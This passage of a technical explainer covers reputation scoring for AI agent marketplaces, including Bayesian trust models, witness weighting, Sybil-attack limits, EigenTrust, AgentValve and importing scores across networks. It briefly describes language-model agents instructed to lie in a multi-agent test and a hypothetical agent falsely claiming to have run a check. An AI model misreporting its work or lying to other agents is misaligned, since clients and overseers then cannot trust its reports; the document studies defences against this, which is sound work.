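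Another option is to reduce the weight of old evidence with each new rating instead of each day, as Jøsang and Ismail do, so that A loses nothing while it is idle. But ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove that this kind of decay also limits certainty. If each new rating multiplies the weight of the old ones by 0.9, the total weight approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which is 10, so a thousand ratings support no more confidence than ten undecayed ones.

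They also examined when decay improves forecasts. Their model agent had four hidden states, in which it succeeded 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. When the agent was more likely to switch states before the next job than to stay, the best forecast used no decay, because recent results were little help in predicting the next one. Decay helped when states usually lasted longer. But when the agent stayed in the same state more than 90% of the time, the forecast error became very sensitive to the rate of decay, and for an agent that never switched, no decay was again best.

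An AI agent that changes only when someone updates it is probably in this very stable range, where a badly chosen half-life does the most harm. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that keeps a share 1 − 1/m of the old evidence at each rating, where m is roughly the number of jobs over which behaviour should stay the same. If P updated A about every 50 jobs, North would keep 98% of the old evidence at each rating. They point out that nobody has explained how to estimate m. In a network of AI agents, version records could help because they show how often agents change.

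### How far to believe a witness

So far North has taken each rating at face value. A client that has dealt with A directly may want to combine its own experience with reports from others. Adding all the counts together works if every witness is honest and the agent treats all its clients alike. But a dishonest witness can gain influence by exaggerating how many interactions it has had. In an example by Teacy and colleagues, a client has a mean of 0.66 based on about 800 interactions. A report of 50% success over about 400 interactions lowers it to 0.61, while the same rate over about 10,000 lowers it to 0.51.

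In TRAVOS, a client judges witnesses by the accuracy of their earlier reports. For example, a witness might tell a client that an agent has done 15 jobs well and 5 badly. The report's mean is 16/22, or 0.73. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, and this report falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The client looks up every time it hired an agent after the same witness gave a report in that band. If there were 10 such jobs and 7 went well, the client's evidence is Beta(8, 4). About 54% of that curve lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the client gives the witness an accuracy of 0.54.

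TRAVOS then moves the report toward Beta(1, 1), the distribution that represents complete ignorance. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 0.5 and a much larger standard deviation (spread) than the report. TRAVOS keeps 54% of the difference between the two means and 54% of the difference between the two standard deviations. Converted back into counts, the report becomes about 2.8 good jobs and 1.3 bad ones, so the client treats the witness's 20 jobs as about four.

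If only 2 of the 10 earlier jobs had gone well, the report would carry almost no weight. If the client had never used this witness before, the accuracy would be 0.2 and the 20 jobs would count as about one. This default suits South, whose members have no history with A's clients on North. How much South should discount North's scores as a whole is a separate problem.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 service providers and 20 witnesses. They compared it with a version of the Beta system that assumes most witnesses are accurate and ignores reports far from the average. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors were no larger than the other system's and shrank as the client gained experience with the witnesses, while the other system did not improve. When all of them lied, both systems did worse than a client who always guessed 0.5. With half the witnesses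 lying and only ten past dealings with each, clients who combined reports with their own experience were for a time less accurate than clients who used their own experience alone. This did not happen with 20 dealings.

TRAVOS judges witnesses by how jobs turned out, so a dishonest witness looks accurate until a missed security flaw is discovered. It also assumes that agents don't change their behaviour, so a witness who honestly praised agent A before A was updated could lose credibility for A's later mistakes.

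### The deviation test

A quicker way to judge a report is to compare it with what the client already believes. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in RAPS, a system for language-model agents that solve problems together. The method comes from ad-hoc wireless networks, where devices pass on each other's messages without a central router and some devices cheat.

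Each RAPS agent keeps three Beta scores for every other agent it deals with. One records its own checks of the other agent's messages, another records how credible the other agent is as a witness, and the third combines direct and reported evidence. Jøsang and Ismail's system discounts feedback according to the rater's general reputation. Separating conduct from credibility is a clear improvement, because an agent that translates well can still rate others dishonestly.

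RAPS scores measure misbehaviour, so lower is better. After each new observation, the agent multiplies both of its counts by 0.9 and adds 1 to one of them. It sends work only to agents whose expected rate of misbehaviour is below 0.7. A stranger's expected rate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one bad message and 0.77 after two, so without reports from others, the agent excludes a stranger after two bad messages.

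When a witness offers a report, the agent calculates

|witness's mean − own mean| / √(witness's variance + own variance),

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the result reaches a set threshold, the report fails the test and the witness loses credibility. Otherwise the report passes, and the agent adds a fraction of the witness's counts to its own. It also accepts failed reports from witnesses it already trusts, which leaves room for a reliable witness to warn of a sudden change. (The printed condition for trusting a witness seems to be the wrong way round. The credibility score counts failed tests, so a trusted witness should be below the threshold, not above it.)

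The test is weakest when a client has little evidence of its own. Suppose it rejects reports more than 2 standard deviations from the client's mean. A client with no experience has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so even the most extreme report is only about 1.7 standard deviations away (0.5/0.29) and passes. A client whose only evidence is A's two good audits has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19. It could reject a very negative report, but false praise can differ from its mean by at most 0.25, or about 1.3 standard deviations, so every flattering report P arranged would pass, however many there were.

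Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They told some of the agents to lie. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Honest agents | Lying agents | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

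The gap is only two questions in the first row but 76 in the fourth. Reputation clearly helped when there were many liars, and it still worked when they outnumbered the honest agents, even though a simple majority vote would fail in that case.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for security audits. The checks came from the same language model that powered the agents, and that model scored 81.7% on MMLU when it answered alone, so it could recognise most wrong answers without any reputation system. Nobody checking A's audit would have that advantage. The liars also lied constantly, without first building up a good record. And because Li and colleagues removed the whole reputation layer, the comparison doesn't separate the gain from witness reports from the gain from direct checks.

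Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group is vulnerable before its agents have any evidence about each other, and suggest carrying scores over from earlier sessions. For North, the deviation test would be most useful as a warning that a report needs checking. Later outcomes, which TRAVOS uses, are a better reason to stop believing a witness.

### Should one score move another?

A network that keeps several scores could update each one separately or let evidence about one change the others. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing different obligations separately, because an agent may behave differently from one service to another. Cairn also keeps a separate running score for each dimension. Its study of Moltbook, described earlier, supports keeping the scores separate, since the lowest-rated agents scored far better on good faith than on reasoning.

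Hu, Wang and colleagues propose the opposite order for language-model agents. They would first combine completion rate, timeliness, resource contribution and the consistency of an agent's records into one weighted score, then apply Bayesian updating and decay to that score. They don't test this part of their system. Combining first is simpler, but it applies the same half-life to qualities that change at different speeds.

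Keeping task types completely separate can waste evidence, however, as in the earlier comparison of debugging and auditing. North could use translation as a weak prior for auditing. If it gave A's translation mean of 0.881 the weight of two jobs, A's auditing mean would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. That looks far too high for only two audits, so North should leave the confidence at 0.40. The composite would then rise from 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.861 if North pooled everything.

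North can measure the right weight by taking agents with long records in both kinds of work and checking how well performance in one predicts performance in the other. If good translators are no better than average at auditing, the weight should be zero. North should also rule out a halo effect as the cause of any link.

Dishonesty needs different treatment. If North's logs showed that A had claimed to run a check it never ran, A's other reports would become doubtful too. North should then give less weight to all earlier evidence that relied on A's own account of its work. The affected scores would move toward 0.5 and carry less confidence, while scores from independent logs, such as turnaround, would stay the same. North shouldn't simply lower A's completeness score, because the discovery doesn't show that A missed any flaws.

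### Should bad outcomes count for more?

Giving failures extra weight stops the mean from forecasting an agent's success rate, even though the harm from one missed flaw can far outweigh the benefit of a good audit. If each failure counted twice, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would have a mean of about 0.82, and clients would expect nearly twice as many failures as they got.

Clients lose different amounts from a failure, so that loss belongs in each client's decision and not in the shared score. If a client would lose nine times as much from a bad audit as it would gain from a good one, it breaks even at a success rate of 90% and should demand a higher rate. Another client might break even at 60%, and both can use the same forecast.

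Even when all ratings count equally, a few failures strongly affect the score of an agent with a long good record. Under the Beta formula, adding three bad ratings to 100 good ones raises the expected failure rate from 1.0% to 3.8%, a somewhat larger proportional increase than in the eBay data described earlier.

Giving bad ratings extra weight makes sense when dissatisfied clients are less likely to leave a rating. If 60% of satisfied clients rated their jobs but only 30% of dissatisfied ones did, counting each bad rating twice would correct the imbalance. North would need to estimate those response rates, perhaps by having experts review a random sample of unrated jobs. Double counting would also double the damage from a false complaint.

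Decay raises a related problem, because bad ratings fade as quickly as good ones. An agent with 4 good jobs and 36 bad ones starts with a composite of 0.146, but after 15 idle days under Cairn's three-day half-life, its composite rises to 0.455. Its operator could get rid of a bad record just by waiting, without changing the agent's name.

Making bad ratings fade more slowly would prevent this but distort the scores of active agents. If good ratings had a half-life of 3 days and bad ones 30, a busy agent that succeeded 90% of the time would have 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units of good evidence for every 0.1 × 30 = 3 units of bad, so its mean would settle at about 0.47. A safer design uses the same half-life for both and keeps serious violations, such as a false claim about a check, in a separate record that stays visible until a reviewer clears it.

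## Limiting fake and colluding raters

The formulas in the previous section count ratings regardless of who submits them. For example, a cheat could register a worthless auditing agent on North, open 20 client accounts and have each one rate an audit as good. The agent's mean would be 21/22, or 0.955, and its composite under Cairn's formula would be about 0.90, well above the 0.60 that A earned with two real audits. Zhang and colleagues cite a median cost of $0.0027 to $0.055 for submitting a rating on ERC-8004, depending on the blockchain, so 20 fake ratings would typically cost about a dollar or less.

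The 20 accounts are Sybil identities, meaning that one party secretly controls them all. Separate operators can have the same effect by agreeing to praise each other's agents, and all of them would pass an identity check. Both practices may be common, since Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of ERC-8004 reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns.

Fake clients can also attack a competitor, and agents with short records are the easiest to damage. Ten false complaints would lower A's auditing mean from 0.75 to 0.21, but its translation mean only from 0.88 to 0.71, because A has fewer auditing ratings.

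### Why a network can't keep every fake out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a network can keep out fake identities without an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. Every message arrives and the cryptography works, so conditions are easier for honest participants than on the real internet. Honest participants can test a newcomer themselves or rely on others to vouch for it.

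To test whether two identities belong to different parties, a network has to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, North could require each new client to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour. An operator with 500 computers could still register 500 clients at once. If clients could solve the puzzle at any time, a single computer could register 24 a day.

Vouching has similar problems. If North accepted any client that five existing members vouched for, five dishonest members could let in any number of fakes. Even if the members were honest, one attacker with one computer could present a different identity to each group of five if they tested newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker could get 20 identities accepted.

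Douceur concludes that a network without an identity authority needs participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and a requirement for more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers this unrealistic for large networks. It seems even less realistic for AI agents, because some operators have far more computing power than others.

The authority can be implicit. A network that allows one identity per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change in their rules could weaken the network's defences. North would depend on domain sellers in the same way if it accepted a domain name as proof of a separate operator.

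### Why a score can't treat everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that, for a large class of scores, a network that can't keep fake identities out can't make them useless either. They model the network as a fixed graph whose links represent members' dealings with each other. In this model, an attacker can add any number of identities and any links between them.

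Cheng and Friedman's result applies to symmetric scores, which Traupman describes as staying the same when someone relabels the members. Such a score depends only on the pattern of links and gives no member special status. Cheng and Friedman call a score Sybilproof if an attacker can't use fakes to raise its score or overtake a higher-ranked member. No useful symmetric score has this property. Giving everyone the same score would be Sybilproof, but clients couldn't use it to compare members.

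An attacker can create a fake copy of every member and reproduce every link between members. The pattern of links around the copy of the best-rated agent is then identical to the pattern around the original, so a symmetric score has to give both the same value.

The share of good ratings and a Beta score that weights all raters equally are both symmetric. The theorem doesn't cover systems that charge for or verify identities, or asymmetric scores, which start from particular members. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric scores based on paths through the graph are Sybilproof.

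### EigenTrust

EigenTrust is asymmetric because it trusts a few parties from the start. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file sharing, where malicious members were offering tampered files. It works in four steps:

1. Each party subtracts its bad experiences with another party from its good ones, and replaces a negative result with zero.
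2. It divides these results by their sum, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. A party with no positive results gives all its trust to the pre-trusted parties.
3. Each party's score is the trust it receives from others, weighted by their own scores.
4. The system reduces these scores by a fixed fraction, a, and gives that fraction of the total to the pre-trusted parties.

In mathematical notation,

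t = (1 − a)C<sup>T</sup>t + ap.

Here t is the list of scores, and p lists the pre-trusted parties' shares, which add up to 1. C is a table in which each row shows how one party divides its trust. The T means the calculation reads the table by column, to find the trust each party receives. Because every score depends on other scores, the system starts with t = p and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

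Suppose North makes agent A its only pre-trusted party. In this invented example, A has hired other agents and was satisfied with nine jobs by B and one by C, so it gives B 0.9 of its trust and C 0.1. B has hired only A and gives it all its trust. C and D belong to the same cheat and trust only each other. With a = 0.2, the equations are:

t<sub>A</sub> = 0.8t<sub>B</sub> + 0.2

t<sub>B</sub> = 0.8 × 0.9t<sub>A</sub>

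t<sub>C</sub> = 0.8 × (0.1t<sub>A</sub> + t<sub>D</sub>)

t<sub>D</sub> = 0.8t<sub>C</sub>

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.559 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Final | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

C and D end with a total of about 0.189. In each round they receive 0.8 × 0.1t<sub>A</sub> from A and keep 0.8 of what they already had. If G is their total, then G = 0.08t<sub>A</sub> + 0.8G, so G = 0.4t<sub>A</sub>. This formula doesn't depend on the number of fakes, so if the cheat added a thousand more behind C, all trusting only members of the group, the whole group would still share about 0.189.

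The next table shows what does change the total.

| Change to the example | Total for C's group |
|---|---|
| C has no fakes and trusts nobody | 0.044 |
| C and D trust each other | 0.189 |
| C adds 1,000 more fakes | 0.189 |
| A gives C 0.2 of its trust instead of 0.1 | 0.328 |
| North has no pre-trusted parties (a = 0) | 1.000 |
| North divides the starting trust equally among all four identities | 0.585 |
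| North divides it equally among 100 identities, 98 of them in C's group | 0.983 |

Without pre-trusted parties, A and B lose a tenth of their trust to C every two rounds and get nothing back, so C and D end up with all the trust. Dividing the starting trust equally makes the score symmetric again, and each new fake then brings in more trust.

The first fake still helps C considerably. If C has no fakes and trusts nobody, its trust returns to A. Once C creates D, trust circulates between them, and C's own score rises from 0.044 to 0.105. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same attack on personalised PageRank, a similar algorithm. EigenTrust therefore limits what a group can gain but is not Sybilproof in Cheng and Friedman's sense.

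North could reduce the group's total to 0.065 by raising a to 0.5, but A's score would then rise to 0.645, mostly because North had chosen it. The choice of pre-trusted parties therefore matters a great deal. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and warn that none of them must belong to a malicious group, but they don't offer a method for choosing these parties.

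EigenTrust also has trouble with complaints. Because step 1 turns negative results into zeros, fake clients can't push A below the score that strangers would give it, but an honest client with ten bad experiences has no more effect than one who never hired the agent. The scores are also relative and add up to 1 across the network, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds 10% of the time. North could use them to weight each rater's opinion and still calculate A's success rate with the Beta formula.

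EigenTrust assumes that parties who do good work also rate honestly. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report that it performs poorly against an attack in which two kinds of malicious members cooperate. For example, one group could do good work and use the trust it earns to promote a second group that cheats. A separate score for rating honesty, as in RAPS, would help only if someone could check the ratings.

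Newcomers are another difficulty because they start with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues send 10% of requests to members with that score so that newcomers can prove themselves. This rule treats all newcomers alike, so if a cheat adds 999 fake members, a single honest newcomer would get only a thousandth of those requests.

### Trust as a limited amount

EigenTrust limits a group's share of the scores, but not how much money clients could lose to the group. Another approach gives each trust link a capacity, such as $100, and lets a payment through only if a path of links has enough capacity to cover it.

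Suppose honest agents have two links to a cheat's group, each with a capacity of $10. No more than $20 can cross into the group at once, even if it contains thousands of fake agents with $1,000 links to each other. Computer scientists call such a set of boundary links a cut, and its total capacity limits what can flow across it. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) used a similar idea in SybilGuard, a defence based on social networks whose links represent relationships between people. They reasoned that a malicious user can create many identities but few trust relationships. Links between AI agents may be easier to obtain if purchases create them automatically.

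A network could score each agent by the maximum flow from a client to it. No fake could then score higher than the cheat who created it. But Stannat and colleagues point out that many fakes can each get a decent score and together gain far more than the cheat could alone. If 1,000 fakes each had a score that justified a $20 payment, clients could lose $20,000 through a boundary with a capacity of only $20. To prevent this, the network has to deduct each payment from the capacity that supports it.

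### How AgentValve reserves trust

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve does this with a program on a blockchain. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 design for conventional online marketplaces. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to pay $50 to an agent it has never used. The shop trusts A with up to $80, and A trusts that agent with up to $60. Separate software finds this route, and the blockchain program checks it, transfers the money, and reserves $50 of the trust on each link. The shop's rating then determines what happens to the reserved trust.

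| Available trust | Shop to A | A to the other agent | Shop to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $80 | $60 | $0 |
| While the payment awaits a rating | $30 | $10 | $0 |
| After a positive rating | $80 | $60 | $50 |
| After a neutral rating or no rating | $80 | $60 | $0 |
| After a negative rating | $30 | $10 | $0 |

A positive rating creates a direct link, so the shop can hire the same agent again without going through A. If the shop doesn't rate the job before a deadline, anyone can release the reservation. A negative rating prevents clients from relying on the same $50 of trust again, but it doesn't return the shop's money, because the agent has already received it.

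The other agent can also rate the shop, but a negative rating reduces only that agent's own trust in the shop, if it has any. Sellers therefore have little power to retaliate.

The reservations let Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on losses. Any route from an honest client to a dishonest agent must cross at least one link from an honest agent to a dishonest one. A $50 payment therefore reserves at least $50 of capacity on such links, and no other payment can use that capacity while it is reserved. If these links have a total capacity of $200, honest clients can have at most $200 at risk at once, however many fakes the cheat creates.

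The limit covers only the money at risk at any one moment, not losses over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if clients don't notice or report a failure before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the cheat can repeat the fraud. This is a serious weakness for security audits, where a missed flaw may stay hidden for months. A client who rates a flawed $100 audit positively also adds another $100 to the amount at risk. A longer deadline would give clients more time to notice failures, but it would also tie up trust that honest agents need.

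### Limiting malicious complaints

Because a negative rating destroys trust along the whole route, a malicious buyer could use complaints to damage links between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage with two rules. First, a malicious buyer can get a link into the honest part of the network only by paying an honest agent and rating it positively. The link's capacity equals the payment, and a later complaint uses up that capacity. Second, a route may have at most H links. At least one link on the malicious buyer's route leads from the dishonest part into the honest part, so a complaint can damage at most H − 1 links between honest agents.

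Together, these rules limit the honest trust that attackers can destroy to H − 1 times what they have paid honest agents. If H is 6, payments of $100 could destroy up to $500 of trust. In a test network that Zhang and colleagues built to be as vulnerable as possible, the damage reached this limit. In a network based on real Ethereum payments, the damage averaged 3.6 times the payments when H was 8, compared with a limit of 7.

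The attacker may receive useful work or a refund in return for these payments, so they are not necessarily a loss. The limit also does not account for which links the attacker chooses. In the Ethereum network, which had 1,628 links, removing the most important link cut off about 12% of the pairs of agents that had been connected by a route, and removing the 50 most important cut off about 51%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most important 1% of links from a denser artificial network, less than 1% of connected pairs were cut off.

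An attacker can also block trust without complaining. It makes a payment through honest agents, waits for the deadline without rating it, and repeats. If the money goes to one of the attacker's own identities, repeating this costs little more than transaction fees. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest limits on simultaneous requests from less trusted agents, but haven't solved it.

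### What the tests and costs show

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss limit by adding between 1 and 10,000 Sybil identities to a dishonest part of the network. They compared AgentValve with two simpler rules, one that raises an agent's spending limit with its number of positive ratings and one that raises it with the value of its rated transactions. Adding 10,000 Sybil identities raised the amount at risk 10,000-fold under both simpler rules but didn't change it under AgentValve.

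This confirms that the program follows the theorem, but it doesn't test the program against resourceful attackers. The trust from honest agents to the dishonest part of the network stayed fixed throughout, whereas a real attacker would try to increase it. In building the network, Zhang and colleagues also optimistically treated every past payment between owners of ERC-8004 agents as if the payer had been satisfied.

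Many honest payments also failed. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 in the Ethereum network, and for 44 of them no set of routes had enough capacity. With at most six links in a path and four paths per payment, 41 payments went through. With ten links and eight paths, 50 did, but the longer paths raise the limit on malicious damage from five times the attacker's payments to nine times. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with more links, every payment went through with the ten-link, eight-path limits, so some of these failures may disappear as the market grows.

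At the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, approving a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. They consider the single-link case common and important because 87% of the payments in their data were between parties that had already dealt with each other. A path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56, and submitting a rating costs a few cents more. These amounts hardly matter for a $500 audit but would make one-cent payments for a tool or data source impractical.

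AgentValve, like EigenTrust, depends on trusted starting parties, which Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots and assume to be honest. A new provider can buy an initial link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. To qualify for a $500 audit immediately, A would have to pay $500. It could instead pay $20 and take small jobs until satisfied clients had given it more trust, but few security audits cost $20. New buyers don't pay this fee, but the provider they choose must already have enough capacity from a TrustRoot.

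The fee means a cheat can't get starting trust for free by creating more identities. But an honest newcomer pays the same fee, and an operator that registers ten agents pays it ten times.

AgentValve also does not distinguish between kinds of work. Clients who trust A because of its translations would create capacity that A could use for audits. A network could keep a separate graph for each kind of work, but each graph would have fewer links and so reject more payments. AgentValve is better suited to limiting how much a client can lose than to predicting whether A will do a good audit, so South would still need A's scores.

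### Caps, identity checks and fees

A network can also limit fake raters without calculating trust along paths, by capping each operator's influence. North would combine all ratings of an agent from one operator's accounts and count them as at most, say, two ratings. The cheat's 20 fake ratings would then give its agent a composite of 0.60, the same as A's. Ten false complaints from one operator would lower A's auditing mean to 0.50, compared with 0.21 without the cap.

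The cap also limits honest clients, since a company that had bought 500 audits from A would have no more influence than one that had bought two. A gentler rule would count the square root of the number of ratings, so 500 ratings would count as about 22 and 20 as about 4.5. But a cheat could get around either rule by posing as several operators. Twenty fake operators with one rating each would still count as 20, so both rules depend on how well North checks who the operators are.

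According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities, but in practice someone has to check each identity manually or in person. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities. Proof of personhood can replace documents in some cases, though people may still rent out their accounts. Neither method would prevent collusion among real operators, such as a group of 20 who give each other high ratings.

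A fee for each rating works without identity checks, but it has to be high enough to make fraud unprofitable. If 20 fake ratings helped a cheat win a $500 contract and deliver a worthless audit, the fee would have to be more than $25 per rating. Few honest clients would pay that, since they already have little reason to leave ratings.

A better option is to accept ratings only for paid jobs and take a commission on each job. A cheat that hires its own agent gets the price back but loses the commission. With a 5% commission, 20 fake audits at $500 each would cost the cheat $500. Honest clients could still leave ratings for free, although they would probably pay part of the commission through higher prices. This option also needs the lower weight for cheap jobs suggested earlier, because 20 fake audits at $1 each would cost the cheat only $1 in commission.

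| Method | What an attacker needs | Cost to honest parties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per operator | several operator identities | large clients lose influence | fake operators |
| Identity check | false, stolen or rented identities | time, money and privacy | real operators who collude |
| Fee per rating | money for each fake rating | fewer honest ratings | fraud worth more than the fees |
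| Commission on jobs | money for each fake job | higher prices | cheap jobs, unless they count for less |
| EigenTrust | trust from a well-connected honest party | newcomers start at zero | badly chosen pre-trusted parties |
| AgentValve | capacity from honest agents | entry fees and rejected payments | failures that nobody reports |

North can combine these methods depending on how much a bad job could cost. For audits, it could verify the operators of both agents and clients, cap each operator's influence, and take a commission. For small translation jobs, a commission and a loose cap on unverified accounts might be enough, because a full identity check could cost more than the work.

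## Accepting scores from other networks

North's caps and identity checks make its scores more believable, but South has no authority over North and can't see how well either works. Before it uses A's record, South has to decide what to ask for, what North's ratings mean on South, and how much weight to give them.

### What a network can export

North could send the raw evidence about A, signed statements about particular jobs, or a finished score. The more South can check, the more A's clients have to reveal.

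| Export | What South can check | What A's clients give up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence (reports, logs, individual ratings) | the work itself, and any score South calculates from it | names, prices and possibly unrepaired security flaws |
| Signed statement about one job | who signed it, when, for which version of A, and whether the signer withdrew it | the fact that they hired A, unless they sign under a pseudonym |
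| Finished score | who issued it and when | very little, unless A has so few ratings that a change exposes one client's opinion |

Raw evidence from security audits is especially sensitive. A's report on the shop's booking program lists flaws that an attacker could exploit until the shop fixed them. Signed statements avoid this problem, but P chooses which ones to show, as with the references in FIRE. North could also sign the total number of audits A has completed, so South would notice if P showed only two out of three.

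A finished score gives South the least information, because it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A signed summary of the number of good and bad jobs for each context, version and month is a good compromise, because South could apply its own prior and half-life without learning the clients' names. But as with published averages, a summary of only two audits could still expose a client's rating.

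### From North's record to South's

South first checks the record's signature against the public key of North, the issuer that computed and signed the record, and confirms that it accepts North as an issuer. Hood describes two ways to decide which keys to trust. South can keep its own list or look keys up through an organisation's existing login system. If the lookup fails, South should treat the issuer as unverified rather than fraudulent, because a broken connection isn't evidence of fraud.

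South then has to check that the agent asking for work is the one in North's record. It can send A a random number and have A sign it with both the key North knows and the key A uses on South. The identity check from Agent Name Service could help. South should also check that A is still running the version North rated. Xiong and colleagues found that agents' scores on one blockchain do not carry over to another, and they want a verifiable link between identities before anyone shares scores. But P can choose to link A to a good record and leave out a bad one, so South also needs to know who P is.

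The next step is to translate North's scores into South's terms. South needs a score for how complete A's audits are, but North's clients rated them only as "good". South should store that as client satisfaction and leave completeness blank. Even when both networks measure the same quality, they may use their scales differently. Four stars out of five is a poor rating on a network where nearly everyone gets five. South can find out what four stars on North usually corresponds to on its own scale by comparing the scores of agents that have worked on both networks.

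South also checks when the jobs took place and queries North for any ratings that clients have since disputed or withdrawn. It then compares job numbers with the records it already holds, removes duplicates, and discounts the rest according to how much it trusts North.

### Discounting by trust in the issuer

Subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain opinions, offers a standard discount. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. As *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains, good evidence supports belief, bad evidence supports disbelief, and more evidence of either kind reduces uncertainty. With the neutral prior used earlier, A's 36 good translations and 4 bad ones give

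belief = 36/42 = 0.857

disbelief = 4/42 = 0.095

uncertainty = 2/42 = 0.048.

The expected value is belief plus half the uncertainty, or 0.881, the same as the Beta mean.

South forms an opinion of North in the same way. Suppose South has compared eight of North's earlier scores with how the agents later performed, and found six accurate and two misleading. Its belief in North is then 6/10, its disbelief 2/10 and its uncertainty 2/10. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the rule for combining the two opinions:

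new belief = belief in North × North's belief in A

new disbelief = belief in North × North's disbelief in A

new uncertainty = everything left over.

| A's record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, from North | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.881 |
| Translation, discounted by South | 0.514 | 0.057 | 0.429 | 0.729 |
| Auditing, from North | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
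| Auditing, discounted by South | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.650 |

South's doubts about North only make South less certain about A, which is reasonable because praise from an unreliable issuer is not evidence that an agent is bad.

Converted back into counts, the discount reduces A's 40 translations to the equivalent of about 2.7 jobs. If t is South's belief in North, even an endless record from North can't count for more than 2t/(1 − t) jobs, which is 3 when t is 0.6 and 18 when t is 0.9. South could instead multiply North's counts by 0.6, which would leave 24 jobs and an expected value of 0.869. The strict limit makes sense if North might invent whole records, because a long record is then no more believable than a short one. If the only concern is that some of North's raters are careless, scaling the counts is better.

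South should also rate North's reliability separately for each kind of work, because North may be good at spotting bad translations but poor at spotting bad audits.

### Carrying reputation between contexts

*A Multidimensional Reputation Scheme for Identity Federations* (Agudo, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez, 2009) proposes a formula for using a person's scores from several websites at a new one. In an identity federation, people log in to many websites through one identity provider. Each website sends visitors to the provider, which confirms their identity and sends them back with credentials. Under the proposed scheme, websites also report each user's reputation to the provider. The provider stores one value per website and can estimate a value for a website the user has never visited.

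The estimate depends on why people care about their reputation at each site. Agudo and colleagues list four motives:

- ego, or status, as on Advogato, a community of free-software developers
- reward, as on Epinions, which gave reviewers a share of its income
- fear of punishment, as on forums that ban people
- profit, as on eBay.

Each site gives every motive a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. These weights form the site's reputation definition vector. The idea is that a score is more valuable when its owner has a strong reason to protect it, and more relevant when the old and new sites appeal to similar motives.

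If r<sub>i</sub> is a user's reputation at site i, v<sub>i</sub> is that site's vector, and v<sub>0</sub> is the new site's vector, then the weight of site i and the user's federated reputation are

w<sub>i</sub> = 1 − ‖v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>‖

federated reputation = Σ w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>.

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two vectors. Agudo and colleagues work an example with just two motives and a new site that is 0.3 profit and 0.7 ego:

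| Site | Profit | Ego | Weight | First user's score | Second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Epinions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| eBay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Estimate from all three** | | | | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Estimate without eBay** | | | | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Both users have the same plain average, 0.53, but the first has a better reputation at the sites that resemble the new one. The last row applies an optional filter that ignores sites with a weight of 0.5 or less. Agudo and colleagues measure an estimate's accuracy by the average weight of its sources, but don't test whether the estimates predict users' behaviour. Excluding eBay raises that average from 0.62 to 0.79, which shows only that the remaining sites are more similar to the new one.

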